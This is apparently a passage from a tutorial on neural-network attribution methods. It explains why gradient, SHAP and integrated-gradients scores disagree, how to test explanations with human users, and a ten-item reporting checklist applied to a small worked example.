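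Agreement on the simplest measure, the share of top inputs that two lists have in common, is weak evidence here, even though it looked better than agreement on the other measures. Two lists of five inputs picked at random from the same seven would share 71% of their entries on average.

The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is expected even for a linear model, because the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while the second measures how much each input contributes to the output. For 2·x1 + x2 at (0.1, 1), the slopes are 2 and 1, so x1 ranks first. Multiplied by the inputs, they are 0.2 and 1, so x2 ranks first.

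In a follow-up study, people were asked how they dealt with such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When they did choose a method, they often chose KernelSHAP.

Sarpong and Commey propose checking for different questions before declaring a dispute:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output (for instance the class score, not the probability) and treat the same things as inputs.
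2. Compare the baselines and the way each method replaces absent inputs.
3. Run each method with many more samples or steps to measure its approximation error.
4. Report a disagreement only if these match and the scores still differ.

Some methods score inputs by removing them. Herbinger and colleagues show that if two such methods replace the removed inputs in the same way, their scores can differ only because of interactions. If the methods treat interactions in the same way, their scores can differ only because the inputs depend on each other.

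At (0.9, 0.2) in the running example, with a baseline of (0, 0), adding each input alone gives scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Removing each input when both are present gives 0.5 and −0.2, and the Shapley values are 0.7 and 0. The methods differ only in how much of the −0.4 interaction they include in each input's score. Adding includes none of it, removing includes all of it, and Shapley values include half. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.1), every combination stays in one linear region, so all three methods give 0.4 and −0.1.

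Splitting the data into regions can test whether interactions cause two explanations to disagree. Herbinger and colleagues did this for a multilayer network that predicts bicycle rentals. Using up to eight regions reduced the gap between individual curves and partial dependence to 3% of its original size on test data. The gap between ordinary and conditional permutation importance, which comes from dependent inputs, fell to 2%.

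Two methods conflict when they are meant to calculate the same quantity but give different scores. DeepSHAP is meant to calculate Shapley values, but at (0.9, 0.2), with a baseline of (0, 0), its scores differ from the exact values, so it is wrong there. A majority vote among methods would not correct the error, because integrated gradients and gradient times input give the same scores as DeepSHAP.

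### Tests with people

An accurate explanation may still not help its readers. Two tasks directly test whether it does. In one, people see explanations for some cases and then predict the network's output for new ones. In the other, they review a set of predictions that includes known errors and mark those they would reject.

The first task shows why an explanation has to fit its use. A reader given only the Shapley values for the running example at (0.9, 0.2) will probably expect the output to stay the same if x2 rises to 0.5, while one given the rule "if x1 > x2, return x1 − x2" will correctly predict a fall to 0.4.

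Both tasks need one group that gets no explanation and another that gets a wrong one, such as the explanation of a different case. Without the wrong-explanation group, researchers cannot tell whether people benefited from the content or just from spending more time on the case. In the error task, researchers should also count the correct predictions that people reject, because a person who rejected every prediction would find every error.

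Two earlier studies, both cited by Krishna and colleagues, give reasons to run such tests rather than rely on how clear an explanation seems. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists did not understand common explanation tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes.

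A planted error makes the second task easier to score. Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, who inserted known shortcuts into the data, confirmed that the model used them, and checked whether explanations ranked them near the top. For tabular data, an analyst could add a column that matches the label in most training records, confirm that shuffling it lowers the network's accuracy, and see whether reviewers can identify the column from the explanation.

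Passing a user test shows that an explanation helps a particular group with a particular task. A simplified explanation can pass because it is right about common cases, so it still needs a test of its fidelity to the network.

### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey's checklist, from July 2026, has ten items for studies that use relevance scores. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The last column applies the checklist to the running example.

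| Item | What to state | Example: integrated gradients at (0.9, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The network, its training data, the case and the exact output explained | Two hidden ReLU units with weights set by hand; numerical output of 0.7 |
| 2. Inputs and display | What counts as one input; any grouping, rescaling or loss of signs | x1 and x2 separately; signed scores, not rescaled |
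| 3. Baseline | The reference input or distribution | (0, 0) |
| 4. Absent inputs | What replaces an input when the method removes or changes it | Its baseline value |
| 5. Path or sampling | The route from baseline to input, or how the method chooses samples | Straight line |
| 6. Axioms | Which ones the method satisfies | Completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance |
| 7. Approximation | Samples or steps, random seeds and remaining error | None; exact calculation |
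| 8. Randomisation | The result of a weight or label test | Reversing the output weight of h1 reverses both scores |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each | Removing x1 lowers the output by 0.5, not the 0.9 implied; moving an input by 0.01 changes its score by 0.01 |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Which failures are likely in this setting | The sign of x2's score depends on the baseline, and the two scores do not show the interaction |

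The ninth item shows why the list is useful. The scores add up to exactly 0.7, but only the removal test shows that they overstate the effect of removing x1.

The checklist covers scores for single predictions, so other explanations need their own entries. For a surrogate, a report should give its size, the range of inputs, and its fidelity on held-out and shifted records. For a plot, it should say how the other inputs were set and mark where real records lie. For a text, it should give the rates of wrong values, signs and ranks. The checklist doesn't require a test with people, although Sarpong and Commey note that tests with experts on real tasks are rare and often the most relevant to decisions. If an explanation is meant to support such decisions, the report should say whether anyone has tested it for that use.
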